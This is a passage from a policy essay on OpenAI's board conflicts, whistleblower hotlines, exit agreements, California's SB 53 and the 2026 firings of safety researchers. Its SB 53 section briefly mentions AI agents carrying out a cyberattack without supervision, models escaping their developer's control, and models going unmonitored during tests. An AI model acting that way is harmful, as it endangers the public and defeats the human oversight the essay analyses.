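A customer's chief executive would not usually have an interest in a deal between OpenAI and Helion, so Delaware law would probably let Vince or Vélez vote on it. It is harder to say whether they would challenge Altman. Taylor's company depends on OpenAI's models, and Altman runs OpenAI, which sets their price and quality. As chair, Taylor also leads the board that reviews Altman's conflicts. Nothing public suggests that either man has done the other a favour, but independence tests are meant to identify this sort of relationship.

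Safety decisions raise a similar problem. A bank or chatbot company that relies on OpenAI may want the next model as soon as possible, or at a lower price. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering such interests, but a director who would benefit from an early release may, without noticing, find the arguments for it more persuasive.

### The congressional inquiry and the letters to the SEC

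The House committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. Its chairman, James Comer, said it was investigating whether nonprofits' money went into start-ups to inflate their value and benefit insiders. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee and copies of every conflict-of-interest policy it had had since 2015. If OpenAI complied, the committee now has the company's current policy, which has not been made public.

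The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and its evidence came from press reports and the trial. The committee does not appear to have announced any findings or further steps by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which a new committee would have to take up the inquiry again.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. No court has made such a finding. Their stronger argument, reported in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), was that state pensions would be "forced buyers", because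 a company as large as OpenAI would soon be part of the pooled funds they hold. These pensions may therefore have to invest even if they object to Altman's conflicts.

The SEC declined to comment to Reuters. OpenAI filed its preliminary paperwork about four weeks later, AP (2026) reported. The filing is confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the SEC has asked about conflicts. In a July opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the Eyes on OpenAI coalition went further than the attorneys general and urged the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks.

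The listing may do more than either letter, because the usual US rules require a company going public to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. The company must also describe its policy for approving such deals and name its independent directors. But the coalition warned that the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for companies with higher valuations.

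### Whether disclosure is enough

Defenders of the current board can point to the inexperience that Ilya Sutskever blamed for the rushed dismissal in 2023. People who understand the AI business usually work in it or invest in it. So many companies use OpenAI's products that barring customers' executives from the board would rule out a large share of the world's chief executives. On this view, OpenAI should disclose the ties, let directors step aside when necessary, and accept the remaining conflicts in order to have directors with expertise.

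The argument is fairly convincing for someone like Vince, whose bank would be little affected by changing AI suppliers. It is weaker for the board as a whole, because Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have all held senior posts in large organisations, and Not For Private Gain lists no commercial ties for them. OpenAI could find more directors like them, especially among retired chief executives.

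Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in OpenAI's restructuring, as quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Her main concern was people serving on both boards, but the number of ties matters for business deals too. If one director has a conflict, that director can recuse themselves and let the other eight decide, but when six of nine have ties of some kind, the directors reviewing a colleague's conflict often have one of their own and so have a reason not to set too strict a standard.

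Disclosure is least adequate when a chief executive has a large stake in a supplier. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, would not help with Helion, because Altman would still know that he owned a third of it. He could sell the stake or commit any gains to charity, or OpenAI could stop dealing with Helion while he runs the company. Anthropic bans the trustees who elect most of its board from holding its stock directly. For OpenAI's other directors, a reasonable rule would require at least five of the nine to have no business with the company, which would mean replacing two of the six who now do.

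## Whistleblower hotlines and internal reporting

Independent directors can question a deal or a model release only if they hear about it, and employees often notice problems first. OpenAI (2026) says it opened its whistleblower hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month after the board promised one. OpenAI's current policy lets staff report almost any concern about AI safety, but its compliance team decides whether a report reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

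### How a report moves through a hotline

An engineer at an AI company discovers that her team skipped a required safety test. She fills in a form on the hotline's website, which usually belongs to an outside firm such as NAVEX, and leaves out her name. The site gives her a case number and a password so she can log in later to answer questions from the investigators, who never learn who she is.

Those questions matter because anonymous reports often lack the details an investigator needs. But her answers may reveal her identity, especially if only three people knew about the test.

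Someone in the company's compliance, legal or human resources department reads the report and decides what kind of problem it describes. An investigator then collects documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke a rule. Serious cases should go to a committee of the board. The company should then tell the engineer who filed the report what it found, or at least that the investigation is over.

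Management can stop the report at several points, often without breaking any rule:

| Step | How management can stop the report |
|---|---|
| Receipt | The only recipient is an executive who approved the decision to skip the test |
| Classification | The recipient calls it a disagreement about priorities and sends it back to the team |
| Investigation | The investigator works for the people under suspicion, or cannot see the test records |
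| Referral to the board | An executive decides that the case is not serious enough |
| Closure | The company tells the engineer only that the case is closed, so she has no basis for an appeal |

A company can remove most of these weak points by sending each report to two people at once, one of them a director whom management cannot dismiss.

### OpenAI's policy of October 2024

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns, credits OpenAI with being the first leading AI company to publish its internal reporting policy. OpenAI did so under pressure. In spring 2024, its contracts forbidding former staff to criticise the company had caused a scandal, and in August Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, had written to Altman asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers. OpenAI (2024) published the three-page Raising Concerns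 Policy in October. It covered officers, employees and "extended workers", a term that includes contractors, but did not mention former employees.

The policy defined AI safety concerns narrowly, as violations of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. An employee could report a colleague for skipping a test that the Preparedness Framework required, but a danger that no rule covered did not count as misconduct.

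OpenAI staff could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which was open at all hours and was the only route that offered anonymity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that these channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Company lawyers may investigate a complaint well, but their client is the company, not the person who complained.

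OpenAI promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded, and said it could dismiss people who retaliated. It also banned staff from trying to identify people who reported anonymously. These promises were clear but probably hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies generally create no legal rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard American employment contracts leave management free to dismiss staff.

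OpenAI also wrote that it did not prohibit staff from taking concerns or documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, two federal employment agencies, or any other agency that enforces laws. That permission did not extend to journalists or outside safety researchers.

OpenAI handled reports differently depending on how it classified them. It investigated alleged misconduct and sent "certain categories" of these reports, which it did not specify, directly to the board's audit committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, went to the teams responsible for those decisions. OpenAI had discretion over whether to tell employees who gave their names the result. The policy did not guarantee feedback to anonymous senders or set deadlines.

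### A lawful release that an employee thinks is dangerous

Such a policy is hardest to apply when something is dangerous but breaks no rule. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a chatbot in ten days. The release is legal and the model has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, but an engineer believes it will encourage some vulnerable users to harm themselves. Her manager disagrees.

Under the 2024 policy, a launch counted as a business decision, so OpenAI would have referred her report to the people whose decision she was questioning. The promise against retaliation would have covered her, but she would have had no right to an investigation and no clear route to the board.

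OpenAI replaced that text in January 2026 with a 13-page version that handles the engineer's case much better. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which includes any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. She can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which that team manages. Compliance staff then consult experts and can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. A referral to the SSC could matter because the committee could still halt the release.

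But the compliance team can also close the case. It checks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If managers knew about the risk to vulnerable users and accepted it, the team could find that the process had worked, and nobody would have to reconsider the release.

The review might also finish too late. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI counts these targets among the main improvements, but they appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the sender when the review is over but sets no deadline, and even a 30-day limit would not help if the concern were about a launch ten days away.

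The engineer may also wonder how reporting will affect her career. The new policy treats isolating someone as retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a bad performance review after a complaint could be either retaliation or honest feedback. The policy's main text no longer bans trying to identify anonymous senders, although OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would reveal them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired that same January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denies any connection, and outsiders cannot tell whether there was one, so her former colleagues may be reluctant to risk reporting a concern.

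The new policy confirms that if the engineer gives up on internal channels, she can go to Congress, California's attorney general or another authority without telling OpenAI first. But OpenAI doesn't need their approval for its releases, and ten days is a short time to get one of them interested.

OpenAI's policy asks employees to accept that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is defensible, because staff at any large company disagree with many decisions, and the board could not function if every objection led to a formal inquiry. OpenAI could still send the SSC's two nonprofit-only members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, a copy of every safety concern that comes through the Integrity Line and let them choose which to pursue. A hundred reports a year would mean about two a week, which is manageable if the Foundation hires someone to help.

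AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, and found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told the group that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no appeals process, no direct route to the SSC for someone unhappy with the outcome, and no explanation of how independent the compliance team is from lawyers and executives.

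### What other companies have published

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, *Call on AI companies* reported that five of its six target companies had not done so. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies first, then evidence of how well their reporting systems work. It has more than 35 signatories, including academics and former AI company employees.

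| Company | Is an internal reporting policy public? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partly: only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | No, as of January 2026 |
| Meta | No, as of January 2026 |
| xAI | No, as of January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Only a general code of conduct; AIWI does not rate it |

Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that it was the first of these companies to do so without a scandal or pressure from a regulator. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under unpublished policies.

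Anthropic does more than OpenAI to ensure reports reach the board. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises that a board member will receive any complaint about the officer. Under the December 2025 version, such complaints went to the company's president. The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not investigators upheld them, so managers cannot keep a case from the directors by dismissing it.

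But these rules would not help the engineer if the release complies with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because they cover only breaches of it. OpenAI accepts a wider range of safety concerns than Anthropic but has a less reliable way of getting them to its directors. A good policy would cover OpenAI's wider range and reach the directors as reliably as Anthropic's does.

Much less is known about the others. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees. It still described the policy as private in the institute's November survey. The reason is weak, because prospective employees would want to read the policy and outsiders depend on employees to speak up. Google has a whistleblowing system, but AIWI's *AI Companies* reports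 that an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands ranked it among the bottom three. Microsoft's public code of conduct describes a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, but it does not appear to explain how the company would handle a concern about a dangerous AI model that breaks no law.

Publication would also help staff. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken training on internal reporting. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to it, so the interviews cannot show how common such distrust is.

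### Evidence from other industries

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of whether hotlines work. NAVEX gave the researchers records of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. The records contained no names or text but covered subjects such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft, according to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an early version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system, based on how many reports staff made, how much information they gave and how often managers followed up. They compared this with the company's lawsuits and government fines.

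Companies that used their hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less in settlements. The association was stronger over three years. JD Supra, citing an early version of the study, reports 20.4% less in settlements and adds that companies with more internal reports had fewer whistleblower complaints to a federal agency.

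Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports doesn't mainly reflect how much misconduct a company has, and that staff at many companies with few reports see problems and keep quiet. A company with 20 serious problems whose staff report half of them gets ten reports, while a company with 40 whose staff report one in ten gets only four and looks healthier to a director who sees only the totals. Boeing's managers faced this ambiguity in 2023, when reports to the company's Speak Up portal fell.

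Hotlines may still achieve less than the correlation suggests. In the study, companies that used their hotlines more tended to be older and more profitable. Welch told Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that larger and more profitable firms have more resources for good governance. Researchers can adjust for profits and size much more easily than for honest management, which might both encourage reports and prevent lawsuits. Every company in the data was also a NAVEX customer, so the study does not compare companies with and without a hotline.

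Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company might respond to an early warning by fixing the problem or by quietly settling with the person who complained. Both would reduce lawsuits, but a settlement alone wouldn't protect anyone else.

Companies' own estimates are more favorable. AIWI cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. EQS sells hotline software, so it has a commercial interest in that result, and companies can't count losses they never discovered.

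None of this research shows that a hotline would expose a dangerous AI model. Most of the reports Stubben and Welch studied concerned familiar kinds of wrongdoing, for which companies already have rules and trained investigators. An AI safety concern may instead involve a disagreement between experts about something that has not happened yet.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo had a busy ethics hotline for years while its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over as many as two million such accounts.

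Bill Bado, a former Wells Fargo banker in Pennsylvania, told CNNMoney in 2016 that he had refused to open fake accounts, called the bank's hotline and emailed human resources. The bank fired him eight days after the email, giving lateness as the reason. Other former employees told CNNMoney similar stories. In April 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to rehire a Los Angeles manager and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had fired him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his supervisors and the hotline. Wells Fargo disputed the order, but his case is stronger evidence of retaliation than the press interviews because a federal agency investigated it and sided with him.

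The bank's case also shows that a high number of reports is not always reassuring. In January 2010 its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked a senior executive, Carrie Tolstedt, about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning abuse of sales incentives. According to the regulator's 2017 review of its own work, she attributed the number to a culture that encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. That was a poor explanation for hundreds of complaints about the same practice, although Stubben and Welch's results would later make it sound plausible. The regulator acknowledged that its examiners had not followed up properly.

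AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure does not show that most internal reports lead to retaliation, because most whistleblowers try their own company first, including about three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a company cannot retaliate against a whistleblower it does not know about. Still, employees have good reason to want anonymity and to get a lawyer's advice before reporting something serious.

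### Figures a company could publish

Four figures would tell outsiders much more than the text of a policy, especially if a company published them every year:

| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received per 100 staff, by subject | Whether staff know about the hotline and trust it | An increase can mean more trust or more misconduct |
| Share upheld | Whether investigators take reports seriously | The company decides what counts as upheld |
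| Median time to close a case | Whether staff get an answer while it still matters | Investigators can close cases quickly by doing little |
| Retaliation claims, and how many were upheld | Whether it is safe to report | People who suffer subtle punishment may never make a claim |

NAVEX's benchmark for 2023 was a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 4,000 staff would receive about 63 reports a year, so one that received ten would need to explain why. The Wells Fargo case is a reason to break the total down by subject, because hundreds of complaints about one sales practice mean something different from the same number spread across the company.

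OpenAI does not decide whether anyone did wrong when it reviews AI safety concerns, so the share of these concerns upheld would need a different definition. OpenAI could instead publish how many concerns reached its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and how many led to a change in a test, a safeguard or a release date.

According to AIWI, no major AI company publishes figures like these, although a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information during a review with METR about how its whistleblowing system is used. OpenAI has shown that it can report regularly on a sensitive subject. In September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose unintended behavior by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months.

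When complaints are few, publishing figures could compromise confidentiality, since a single upheld complaint about one safety team could identify the person who made it. A company could combine several years of figures or publish ranges, and let an outside auditor check the details. The auditor could also use the hotline's message system to ask whistleblowers, a year after they reported, whether they had suffered for it. Anonymous whistleblowers could answer without giving their names, and the company would learn about subtle punishment that rarely leads to a formal claim.

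## Secrecy agreements, dismissals and legal protection for employees

An employee whose internal report leads to no action may want to warn a regulator, an outside researcher or the public. Whether she can do so safely depends on the contracts she has signed and on the law. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' equity at risk if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report extreme dangers that involve no lawbreaking, but only if they tell their superiors, certain colleagues or the government. The law does not mention outside evaluators, and one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 says he was fired over how he communicated with an outside evaluator.

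### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general law bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over her, about what she reasonably believes to be a violation.

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company faked a safety test it had described to investors. The law protects her if she reports this, because it is fraud. Her colleague believes that a model that legitimately passed every test could still help someone make a weapon. He has no violation to report, because few laws specify how safe an AI model must be. Before 2026, a Californian company could probably have fired him for reporting his concern to the state.

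Some laws protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Federal government employees have this protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and New York protects private employees who make similar reports. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal protection for private-sector staff generally covers particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed one such law after the fraud at the energy company Enron and another after the 2008 financial crisis, too late to protect anyone who might have warned of either.

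*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies another gap in California's general law, which covers employees but not contractors. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement bars people from revealing a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even using only public information. OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both. The ban on criticism had no end date, and the agreement also forbade employees to reveal its existence.

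OpenAI's staff received much of their pay as equity. Under the company's documents, a departing employee who refused to sign an exit agreement could lose even vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its occasional share sales, the main way to turn equity into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he was risking nearly $2 million.

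The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew about the terms, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticising the company, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

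OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only a partial defence. The threat still worked whenever someone signed and kept quiet, and nobody can count the warnings it prevented.

The agreements were still in force when the board announced its whistleblower hotline in March 2024 and when the Integrity Line opened in April. An employee could have reported a danger through the hotline, resigned because she thought the response inadequate, and then had to choose between her equity and her right to say so in public. The directors may not have known about the exit terms, in which case their governance review missed one of the strongest reasons for staff to stay silent.

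### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking and ordinary whistleblower law did not cover risks that were still legal. The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

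1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
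4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the SSC, which then included Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met only part of the second principle because reports went to the company, not to a regulator or an independent body.

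Companies have good reason to resist the fourth principle, because an employee would decide for herself when the other processes had failed and could then irreversibly publish confidential information. The second principle would reduce the need for the fourth, since staff who can take secrets to a trusted outside body have less reason to take them to the press.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, alleging that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. This complaint had a firmer legal basis than the letter, because an SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such reports. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against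 the company, but OpenAI told staff in its October 2024 policy on raising concerns that they could go to the agency.

### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In January 2026, according to LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests.

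Any employee of a company covered by SB 53 can report a violation of the act. A large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believed that her company was skipping the monitoring that its framework required could tell the attorney general without showing that anyone was in danger.

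Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks that the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, that means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

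- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An engineer who feared that a chatbot would encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves would not qualify, because the deaths would happen one at a time and the chatbot would do none of those three things.

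*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is the kind of danger that qualifies for legal protection, but the employees would also have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on a scale that the attack apparently never reached. They would have had a better claim if they could show that OpenAI was breaking its published framework.

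SB 53 also limits its protection to covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect those who go to a journalist or an outside researcher, even in an emergency. The law does not stop a company from paying former employees not to criticise it in public, as long as they remain free to make protected reports.

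### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Each large developer must run an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, requires the company to give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

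The SB 53 reporting channel fills part of a gap in OpenAI's own policy, which lets the compliance team decide whether a safety concern reaches the SSC. Reports made through the channel must reach the directors, whatever the compliance team thinks of them. But this can take up to three months, and a model can go on sale in much less time.

Under the law, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

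The state's penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, and Kokotajlo had roughly 200 times as much at stake when he refused to sign his exit agreement. A lawsuit by the employee is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

Before passing the bill, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a fair description of the protections for contractors, but it is too strong for the law as a whole, which reverses the burden of proof.

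The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that nuclear tests in Nevada harmed people's health even though they were lawful. The exception could matter to staff who work on OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### The federal bill and European law

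Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger does not threaten a minimum number of deaths. It would also bar contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and usually finishes in December. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The proposal was not yet law when they wrote in August.

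A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could suspend SB 53's protections for employees.

The European Union has a general whistleblower directive, which member states carry out through their own laws. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. Like older American law, the directive does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach.

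| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not yet law in August 2026 | In force |
| People protected | Employees | Employees; the 2026 amendment adds contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who may suffer retaliation |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic ones only, reported by covered employees | Any substantial and specific danger | Not covered |
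| Telling the public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger |

LawAI thinks protection for relatives would be useful in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. An employee in San Francisco probably could not use the European rules to challenge her dismissal, though she could still send information to European regulators.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

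OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team looking for ways to control AI smarter than people, in April 2024. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members. He said the personnel department gave him a warning over it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his firing.

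OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. He had sent a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first, and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at the company.

*OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post about the interview, warned that this was only his side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. It added that he had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign in November 2023, which may have made him unpopular. OpenAI later said that his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Without the dismissal records, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly right if managers who already resented the memo treated a minor breach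 more harshly than they otherwise would have.

### The three dismissals of 2026

Two and a half years later, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported their departure on 1 October. A week later, the three published their letter to the SSC and two other bodies, which warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

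OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details, as reported by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI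 fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, so the chats and the complaint about METR may concern some of the same contacts.

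The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. They could have hidden a leak, but they are also an ordinary privacy setting, and Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to send his memo to OpenAI's directors in 2023. If the messages are gone, both sides may be unable to show what the researchers sent or whether it was harmless. OpenAI has published no evidence of a leak, and no independent body appears to have reported on what happened.

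Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. Some supporters of whistleblowers might hesitate over that promise, because it could protect someone who carelessly gave away the design of a dangerous model.

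### Would SB 53 have protected them?

SB 53 was not in force when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, but the same facts would now support a plausible claim under it. All four researchers worked on safety, so a court might well treat them as covered employees. It is harder to determine whether the law would protect their disclosures, which depends on what they disclosed and to whom.

| Disclosure | Is the recipient on SB 53's list? | Likely result |
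|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, to directors | Probably, as people with authority over him | Possible protection |
| Aschenbrenner's document, to three outside researchers | No | No protection |
| Korbak's communications with METR | No | No protection |
| Balesni's material for work with other companies | No | No protection |
| Chats with Greenblatt | No | No protection |

Aschenbrenner would still have to connect weak security with a catastrophic risk. The definition could cover a stolen model that helped to make a biological weapon, but it would not cover cyberattacks by a stolen model under a foreign government's direction, because people would be in control. His case would be easier to make if OpenAI had broken a promise about security in its published framework, because any employee can report that. If he then proved that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would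 have to show that it would have fired him over the shared document alone.

SB 53 could apply to any of the three researchers fired in 2026 who had complained to a manager about a violation or a catastrophic danger, if that complaint contributed to the dismissal. It could apply even though OpenAI gave another reason. The public accounts do not describe such a complaint, and they give less detail about Wang's case than about the other two. The researchers' letter to the oversight bodies could not have caused their dismissal, because they sent it afterwards.

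### Speaking to embedded assessors

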